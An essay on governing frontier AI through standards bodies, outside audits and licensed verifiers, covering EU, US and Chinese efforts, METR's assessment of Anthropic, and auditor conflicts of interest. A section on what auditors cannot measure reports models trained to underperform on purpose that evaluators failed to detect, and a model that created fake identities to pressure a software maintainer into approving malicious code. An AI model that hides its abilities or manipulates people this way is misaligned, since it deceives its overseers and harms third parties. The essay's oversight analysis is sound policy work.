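*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) matched Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (Terlaak and King, 2006) also found that certified factories grew faster, and that better operations did not explain the growth. The benefit was larger where buyers had more trouble learning about their suppliers. The certificate seems to have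 worked partly as a signal to buyers, which would explain why certification appeals to AI developers.

The best evidence that certification can help the public comes from ISO 14001. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities subject to clean air rules. They found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than others, even after accounting for past emissions and the possibility that cleaner firms were more likely to join. This is a better result than economists found for outside certification under Responsible Care.

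However, *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (Boiral, 2007) examined nine certified organisations in Canada and described much of their adoption of the standard as ceremonial, with documents that satisfied auditors but had little to do with daily work. Thousands of plants can improve on average even if many of them adopt the standard in this way.

Researchers could find these effects because American factories must report their emissions to the government. AI developers publish no comparable record of how often their safeguards fail, so if some developers are certified but don't follow the standard in practice, outsiders will have trouble telling which ones.

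### JTC 21 misses its deadlines

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards that would turn the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into technical detail. High-risk systems include AI used in recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. The standards were to cover ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity.

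The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, an industry group, blames the delay on the complexity of the task, the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee, and requirements that no existing international standard covered. He also describes heated debates about working methods and who could take part.

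One dispute alone took up more than a year. American technology companies wanted JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as its standard for quality management, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's chair, told the group that the ISO standard deals with an organisation and its processes, while the Act deals with products. The experts eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary. Some interviewees suspected large companies of delaying on purpose, but the dispute also had a legal basis, since the Commission rejected the ISO standard.

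CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out what the two bodies called exceptional measures, adopted in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If countries approved a draft at the enquiry stage, it would skip the final vote. This saved time, but anyone with unresolved comments or objections would have to wait for the committee to deal with them in the next version.

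The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. It applies to organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. The other standards were still unfinished in late October.

By then the EU had postponed the rules themselves. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, says that late standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The new dates are:

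- **2 December 2027** for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The original date was 2 August 2027.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels only gave itself more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. The delay also shows what can happen when a law depends on a private committee. The committee was late, so companies had another 12 to 16 months before the duties applied, whether or not any of them intended this.

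Article 41 of the Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards are missing or inadequate. But the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it was not planning to do so at that stage and preferred to support the committee. A fallback power like this puts little pressure on a private standards body when the public authority is reluctant to use it.

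None of these standards covers frontier models as such. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. The first standard for high-risk systems took 41 months from request to legal effect. At that pace, a request in January 2027 would give a standard legal effect in June 2030, although a committee might work faster if it could start from the code of practice.

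### Who sits in the rooms

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names or employers of the people who write their standards. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to belong to JTC 21.

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
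| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55 per cent of the membership. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies, but most of those companies had only one representative. Microsoft and IBM had four each.

The Commission cites a different figure, from a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group sent out in March 2025. It found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The two results may differ partly because they use different categories, since a self-employed consultant could count as "independent" in one and as a consultancy in the other. Both also rely on self-reported information. The campaigners' list is incomplete, because ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the committee's membership at more than 300.

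Headcount is an imperfect measure of influence. Someone who works on a national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the text. Shrishak, a researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and a longtime participant, said drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company with an internal policy can submit it and set the terms of the debate.

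Large companies can also join the standards bodies of every country where they have an office. This matters more than seats in the working groups, because national delegations cast the votes in JTC 21. One expert recalled hearing people from seven countries make similar points in a meeting, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. A delegation's leader must present the position its members agreed, but has some freedom in how forcefully to argue for it. Civil society has very few seats in the national committees that publish their membership, with 4 per cent in France and 2 of 89 members in Britain.

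The EU pays four organisations to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment in standards work generally, though they cannot vote. Their yearly grants average €1.65 million for small firms, €1.37 million for consumers, €833,000 for the environment and €366,000 for trade unions. This funding has given them some influence. The small-firm organisation leads the working group that drafted the quality management standard, the trade unions lead the group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation, ANEC, has experts in every working group. ANEC says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements. Other campaigners have found it harder to take part, and an expert from one non-profit said it took nine months to get access to the documents.

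In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice decided that the public interest requires the disclosure of harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission accepts this only from the day it lists a standard in the Official Journal, so drafts are not covered and people gain access when they can no longer change the text. During drafting, outsiders can comment in the public enquiry, but they cannot see the meeting minutes or who proposed which clause.

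Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman and asked that committees follow the same rules as the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that a ban on conflicts of interest would exclude the companies that build AI and their expertise. Those companies can take part for that reason and still disclose which committee members they employ. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

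Poorer countries have even less say. Only European national bodies vote in JTC 21, although its standards will affect anyone who sells AI in Europe. Each country has one vote in ISO, but writing a standard takes experts with time and travel money, and the rule that five countries must nominate experts favours countries that can afford to send them. A 2004 study cited by Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry and consultants made up half of the participants in ISO's work and non-governmental organisations 3 per cent. ISO has published nothing more recent to show whether participation in its AI work is different. ISO's work still shapes Europe's, since more than a third of the standards under way in JTC 21 closely resembled international ones.

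### The American route through NIST

The United States leaves most standards to private bodies, and a 1995 law requires federal agencies to use those standards where practical. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, supplies research and voluntary guidance. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, describes how organisations can govern, map, measure and manage their risks. Nobody certifies companies against it, and like ISO/IEC 42001, it sets no level of danger at which a developer must stop.

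State law can give voluntary standards some force. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how their safety frameworks incorporate national and international standards. A developer can satisfy that duty with a weak explanation, but if there were a precise standard on, say, testing for cyber capabilities, the attorney general could compare the explanation with it.

In 2025 NIST began an experiment called "zero drafts" to speed up the process. Its staff collect suggestions from anyone interested, write a preliminary text, and hand it to a private standards body for the usual debate and votes. The first topics included how to document models and datasets, and how to test AI systems. The experiment targets the slowest part of the ISO timetable, the two years before enquiry. It could also reduce the advantage of companies that arrive with a policy already written, because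 a public agency would write the first draft. The private body can still rewrite that draft, and its members must still agree.

AI agents are the most urgent subject for standards. In January 2026 CAISI, the testing centre inside NIST, asked the public how to secure agents against hijacking and other attacks. In February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage industry standards, support open technical protocols, and study how agents should prove their identity and authority. If agents' identities could be reliably verified, a company like Hugging Face could more easily tell whose agent had entered its systems. This work depends on CAISI, which has little money and no permanent leader.

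### Chinese standards and company pledges

In China the state plays a much larger part. TC260, a committee under the country's internet regulator, writes standards for cybersecurity and AI. TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The framework describes risks that Western developers would recognise, including help with weapons and loss of human control, and recommends safeguards. It is guidance and carries no penalties.

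Chinese law distinguishes mandatory national standards from recommended ones. A mandatory standard in effect since September 2025 requires services to mark AI-generated content with visible labels and hidden data in the file. Companies also have strong reason to follow some documents that are not mandatory, because regulators rely on them when deciding whether a company may offer a chatbot to the public.

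One of these, which TC260 issued in February 2024, sets numerical thresholds, which ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Its model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The second limit stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything. Most of the risks the document lists concern illegal or politically unwelcome content, discrimination and privacy, so a high score shows little about whether the model could help an expert build a weapon. Still, the document shows that a standard can set a pass mark for a model's behaviour when a regulator wants one.

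For frontier risks, China has relied more on promises. In December 2024 seventeen companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which has close ties to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data, be more open and support research on frontier safety. The commitments resemble those other companies made in Seoul and likewise include no penalty for breaking them.

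## Outside audits of frontier developers

A pledge or a standard is worth little unless someone outside the company can check whether the company follows it. The six signatories of the White House accord are due to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026. But "audit" can mean several kinds of work, some of which would never reveal that a company had broken its pledge.

### Testing a model, reviewing the evidence, auditing the company

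An evaluator might test what a model can do by asking it to attack a simulated network, or by checking whether it refuses to help make a pathogen. The evaluator needs access to the model, preferably including a version without its usual safeguards, because an attacker might find a way past them. These tests do not show who decided to release the model or whether the company monitors how its own staff use it.

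In a review, outsiders judge whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions. They need the unredacted report and, ideally, the data behind it. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has done several reviews for Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed, partly because of its own tests of the model, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to show much, and had counted a missing answer as a "no".

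Reviewers still depend on what the company has written down. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they worked only from the internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it did not remove anything.

In an audit, outsiders compare what a company does with its promises, the law or good practice. They need to interview staff and see logs, training records, safety decisions and how the company divides its computing power. With this access, they can find safeguards that are documented but do not work. For example, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in August an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers (automated filters), which affected its assessment of chemical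 and biological risks. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, so a review of its written evidence would probably have missed it too.

### Four levels of assurance

The most detailed plan for such audits comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), led by Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would look at the whole company, since a model can do damage before it is released. They would choose their own measures instead of checking the company's preferred ones. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

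Audits differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust, so the plan defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor could conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | A particular system has certain properties, if that information is accurate | Best current practice, proposed as the minimum |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, fewer company statements | The company as a whole manages its risks well or badly, with some trust still required | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
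| AAL-3 | Few untested assumptions, and access to all relevant systems and processes | The same, with much more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to expose deception | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

If a developer showed its auditors the records of every training run except one, an AAL-1 auditor would probably not find out. An AAL-2 auditor might notice a discrepancy in the computing budget, but only an AAL-4 auditor could rule out such an omission. After a pilot review in 2025, METR acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game them. For now, even good audits are designed for companies that are basically honest, and they detect mistakes more reliably than deliberate deception.

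Some of the plan's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate models, so they could benefit from a larger market for audits. However, the plan proposes strict rules for auditors, including disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people moving between an auditor and an AI company. It also proposes a separate body to oversee the auditors.

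### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is the best public example of deep access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that they neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through the study it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

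METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, and its team was not unanimous.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4.

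METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. If the 80 per cent figure is right, Anthropic would still be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without the extra help from AI. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their work. METR gave this little weight. A researcher who can set up ten experiments in the time one used to take may still have to wait for computers to run them, or may learn nothing useful from them.

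Anthropic's policy uses a twofold speed-up of its research as a threshold for stronger safeguards. The public version of its August report put the speed-up below that level, but Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

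METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). She wrote that, on her own reading of the November assessment and Anthropic's policy, the threshold "has already been crossed".

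METR published both documents on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Whether or not METR influenced that statement, its access had already benefited the public by revealing how close the company's own estimate was to the threshold, which readers could not have known from the August report.

### Evidence the public cannot see

Those readers still cannot check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The removed evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, but not what was redacted. It wrote that readers had to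 rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

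If METR had found that one new technique explained most of the acceleration, publishing it would have let outside scientists check the estimate. But every rival could also have copied the technique, which could have sped up the race that worries METR's readers. Withholding such details also protects Anthropic's lead, and Anthropic alone decided what to redact, so outsiders cannot tell which redactions protect the public and which protect the company's business.

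Anthropic has since offered better terms. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a METR team. Six METR staff have company laptops, desks and internal tools. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Anthropic cannot veto what they publish and may demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. This would at least let readers know when METR objects, although METR has noted that criticising redactions could cost it future access.

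A better solution is to let someone with legal authority read the full text. Brundage and colleagues suggest sending complete reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators, and giving the public a summary. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand METR's unredacted report, by subpoena if necessary. Officials could then check the reasoning if they had the technical staff to understand it, and rivals would not see it unless it leaked.

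Some critics think METR should not have this role. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is not independent, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of these employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

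METR was willing to contradict the August report, which is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but a developer can send its evaluators away, which a bank cannot do with its supervisors.

### Who pays the auditor

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment except free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. That avoids an obvious conflict of interest, but a non-profit cannot audit a whole industry for free. In most industries the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, and an experiment in India shows that this arrangement can work very badly.

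Since 1996 the most polluting factories in the state of Gujarat have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. But plants could buy an audit for less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some auditors were not taking them.

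Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose half the plants in each of two industrial regions and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
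- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly when the plant was not paying them, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations at plants in the new system, mostly at the dirtiest ones.

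Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so nobody knows which mattered most. The experiment took place in a state where the regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, and often punished violations. The regulator reserved the harshest penalties for the worst offenders, which probably explains why those plants cut pollution the most. More honest audits of AI developers might change much less if no authority acted on them.

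Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that turned mortgages into securities chose and paid the agency that rated them. The bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and then pay only the one whose rating it used, so a strict agency risked losing the business. Many securities with top ratings later collapsed.

Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues suggest that the rating agencies did not simply make honest mistakes. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its client-facing team, and that the size of the gap between the two teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one agency paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared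 to have more business at stake.

An AI auditor could face even more pressure, because there are so few frontier developers. An auditor with three of them as clients could lose a third of its income from them by upsetting one. Paying auditors from a central fund would remove much of this pressure, and a second team could repeat a fifth of the tests on a saved copy of the model. Random assignment would be harder, since only a few organisations can do the work and some may already have ties to a particular developer. AI auditing also lacks an advantage of pollution measurement, where two competent engineers sampling the same pipe should get much the same answer.

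### What an honest auditor still cannot measure

Many of the available tests have become too easy. Once a model solves nearly every task in a test, a much better successor gets almost the same score. According to ai.rud.is, this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research by August 2026, and the company kept its risk rating at "low" with less conviction than before. METR's evaluators have the same problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. As tests become less informative, auditors have to rely more on staff surveys, extrapolated trends and judgement, which are easier to dispute.

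A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In late 2025 researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute ran a game to see whether auditors could detect a model that hides its abilities. One team trained some of five models to underperform on purpose, and another team could not reliably identify which ones. Training the models on a correct example of the task did bring out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform, so a jump in performance did not prove that a model had been hiding its abilities. To find out what a model can do, an auditor may therefore need permission to train it, which is much deeper access than asking it questions.

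Making tests more realistic should make them harder to recognise as tests, but realistic tests can affect real people. Bot Mutiny reports, based on Anthropic's account, that during one of the institute's tests the company's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. Auditors also cannot rely only on a developer's own records, because outside testers have found gaps in the systems developers use to monitor their agents.

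Results also go out of date. If a developer changes a filter in April, a test from March no longer shows how well users are protected. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse automatically when one of them changes. Auditors would monitor fast-changing software continuously, return after a new release or a serious incident, and examine things that change slowly, such as safety culture, less often.

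Outside audits take skilled people. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The number of auditors need not be huge. METR's assessment took about half a year of one person's work. One study of that size for each of AVERI's four kinds of risk, at each of the accord's six signatories, would occupy about 13 people for a year, though repeating the work for every important release would take several times as many people.

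The harder part is finding and keeping people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them, because the companies they audit also want to hire them. One METR evaluator had been discussing a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the work.

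## Private certifiers licensed by government or backed by insurers

A developer can ignore a critical audit if nothing depends on the result. A government can attach consequences to audits by licensing the auditors and giving their certificates legal weight, and an insurer can do so by raising premiums or refusing cover after a bad inspection.

### Regulatory markets

The best-known plan for licensed certifiers comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), they argued that regulation must be "as smart as the AI systems" it covers, and that a market would attract the money and talent this takes. Their scheme works roughly like this:

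1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a limit on how often a model gives useful help with a cyberattack.
2. It licenses private regulators whose methods can achieve that outcome.
3. Every developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that falls short.

One private regulator might read a developer's logs every day, while another might pay hackers to attack the developer's models. If the hackers got the same result for less money, developers would switch to the second regulator, and officials would not have to work out the better method themselves. The scheme differs from self-regulation because the government, not the industry, decides what the rules must achieve.

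Hadfield and Clark's later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), acknowledges that the approach will not always work. It works best where officials can count the outcome, as they can with car crashes. They cannot wait for several AI-assisted epidemics to learn which regulator was careless. Suppose one regulator's clients have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, and a better regulator's clients have a 0.1 per cent chance. After ten years, there is still a 90 per cent chance that the careless regulator's clients have caused no disasters. The government would have to judge the regulator by smaller incidents and test scores, which are harder to interpret.

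### California's verifiers and the shrinking safe harbour

California's SB 813 began as an attempt to put this idea into law. State senator Jerry McNerney wrote it, and Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed verification, sponsored it. The bill's original attraction for developers was a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for firms that follow a recognised standard or hold a recognised certificate. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an earlier version in which a legal presumption could have protected developers of certified models in civil lawsuits.

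Suppose an AI agent sends the wrong instruction to a warehouse robot, which injures a worker, and the worker sues the developer. If a certificate created a presumption that the developer had been careful, the worker would have to find evidence that the developer had been careless. This presumption would give developers a strong reason to get certified, but an injured worker could go uncompensated because the certifier had made a mistake.

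By the summer of 2026 the bill had changed a good deal. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses a text that would have created a seven-member state commission to write two sets of standards, one for meeting California law and a stricter one for exceeding it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. Business groups opposing a related bill had also called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". California legislators had repeatedly proposed compulsory outside audits, including in an early draft of SB 53, but had not yet made them law.

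The version of SB 813 that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 has no commission and very little of the safe harbour. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organisations". The agency's working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. No developer has to hire a verifier. In a lawsuit, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the injured worker could still win. According to CIO Dive, Newsom also signed AB 1405, a companion law that creates a public register of AI auditors.

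Connecticut chose something in between. In June, its governor announced that he had signed a broad technology law (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections*, 2026). The law included a first version of a verification pilot. The legislature also passed a replacement, HB 5222, which would let the consumer protection department approve up to five verifiers for a pilot that runs until March 2031 (OLR, 2026).

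Under HB 5222, the developer in the warehouse case could show its certificate to the court only if the state had approved the verifier to check for that kind of harm. It could not use the certificate if it had acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a correction the verifier had ordered. It also could not use the certificate against the attorney general. These limits are sensible, because a private certificate should not stop the state from enforcing its own laws.

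| Measure | Must developers use an outside verifier? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | No, the law only orders a study | Study due by 1 November 2026 |
| Connecticut, HB 5222 | No | Passed by the legislature, to take effect in October 2027 |
| California, SB 813 | No | Signed, with criteria due by January 2028 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, large developers need a yearly compliance audit | Passed |
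| Federal FRONTIER Act | Yes, under the July text | Revised, not enacted |
| Federal MONITOR Act | Yes, as part of a licensing system for models | Introduced, not enacted |

The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) raises the question of whether anyone can measure AI risk well enough for a system of licensed verifiers to work, which is best settled before licences are issued. Illinois relies on ordinary third-party auditors instead of state-approved verifiers. The auditors check whether a developer has complied with the law and examine its internal controls, and the developer must publish a summary.

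The voluntary schemes in Connecticut and California share a weakness with the White House accord. A developer that expects to fail can choose not to take part. Now that California has reduced the safe harbour, even a careful developer has less reason to volunteer.

### Compulsory verification in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would remove that choice for the biggest companies. Under the July version, as described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), developers with revenue above $5 billion that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years would have to retain a licensed verifier permanently. Those that refused could pay up to $1 million a day. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell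 the commerce secretary, who could suspend work on the model.

The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of incident. The verifier must judge whether the developer has reduced the risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This standard is loose enough that a verifier who expects AI to cure cancer could approve a model that another verifier would reject. Connecticut's applicants would propose their own definition of an acceptable risk for the state to approve. In both cases the private verifier would decide much of what counts as safe, although Hadfield, in a statement released by Fathom, praised the Connecticut pilot as a scheme in which "government sets the safety outcomes".

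Under *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), developers would not have to be verified until at least a year after the government licensed a verifier with room for a new client. If no verifier qualified for a licence, no developer would have to be verified. An online critique of the July bill, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, focuses on the office that would issue the licences.

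Trahan has since revised the bill, without Obernolte's formal support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a bipartisan draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would give the government power to block dangerous models. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on private verifiers, while SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies. SAFE's approach avoids the conflict of interest but requires the government to recruit people it has so far struggled to pay for.

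### Amodei's aircraft model

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would accept either kind of evaluator. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains why his company had previously asked only for transparency. In 2023 and 2024, he argues, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He now thinks the risks are clear enough to regulate frontier models the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft.

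Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test any model above a training-compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or one of several private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, an option he calls "regulatory markets". The government could block or reverse a release, but only because of those four risks and with safeguards against political favouritism. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and report incidents promptly.

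Anthropic published a legislative framework with the essay. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes the framework's terms for evaluators: they would see the developer's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models and publish their disagreements. Anthropic also suggested that governments or a pooled fund pay evaluators, so they would not depend on any one developer.

Unlike an aircraft, which carries no passengers until it is certified, a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as the Hugging Face hack showed a month after the essay. In November, Amodei, who still opposes a general pause, therefore proposed legislation that would reach further into development. Its five elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the whole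 frontier. One suggested limit is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". But SAFE contains something close to his proposed speed limits, since it would let the government's testing centre limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities.

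### Boeing's employees act for the regulator

Aviation has a much better safety record than most industries, but the FAA has long relied on aircraft manufacturers to do part of the certification work. It authorises some of their employees to check designs on its behalf, and the manufacturers pay these employees and control their careers.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. During development Boeing made it much more powerful, allowing it to act at low speed and to move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. It took its readings from a single external sensor. Key FAA officials did not learn how much the software had changed, and Boeing persuaded the agency to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October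 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

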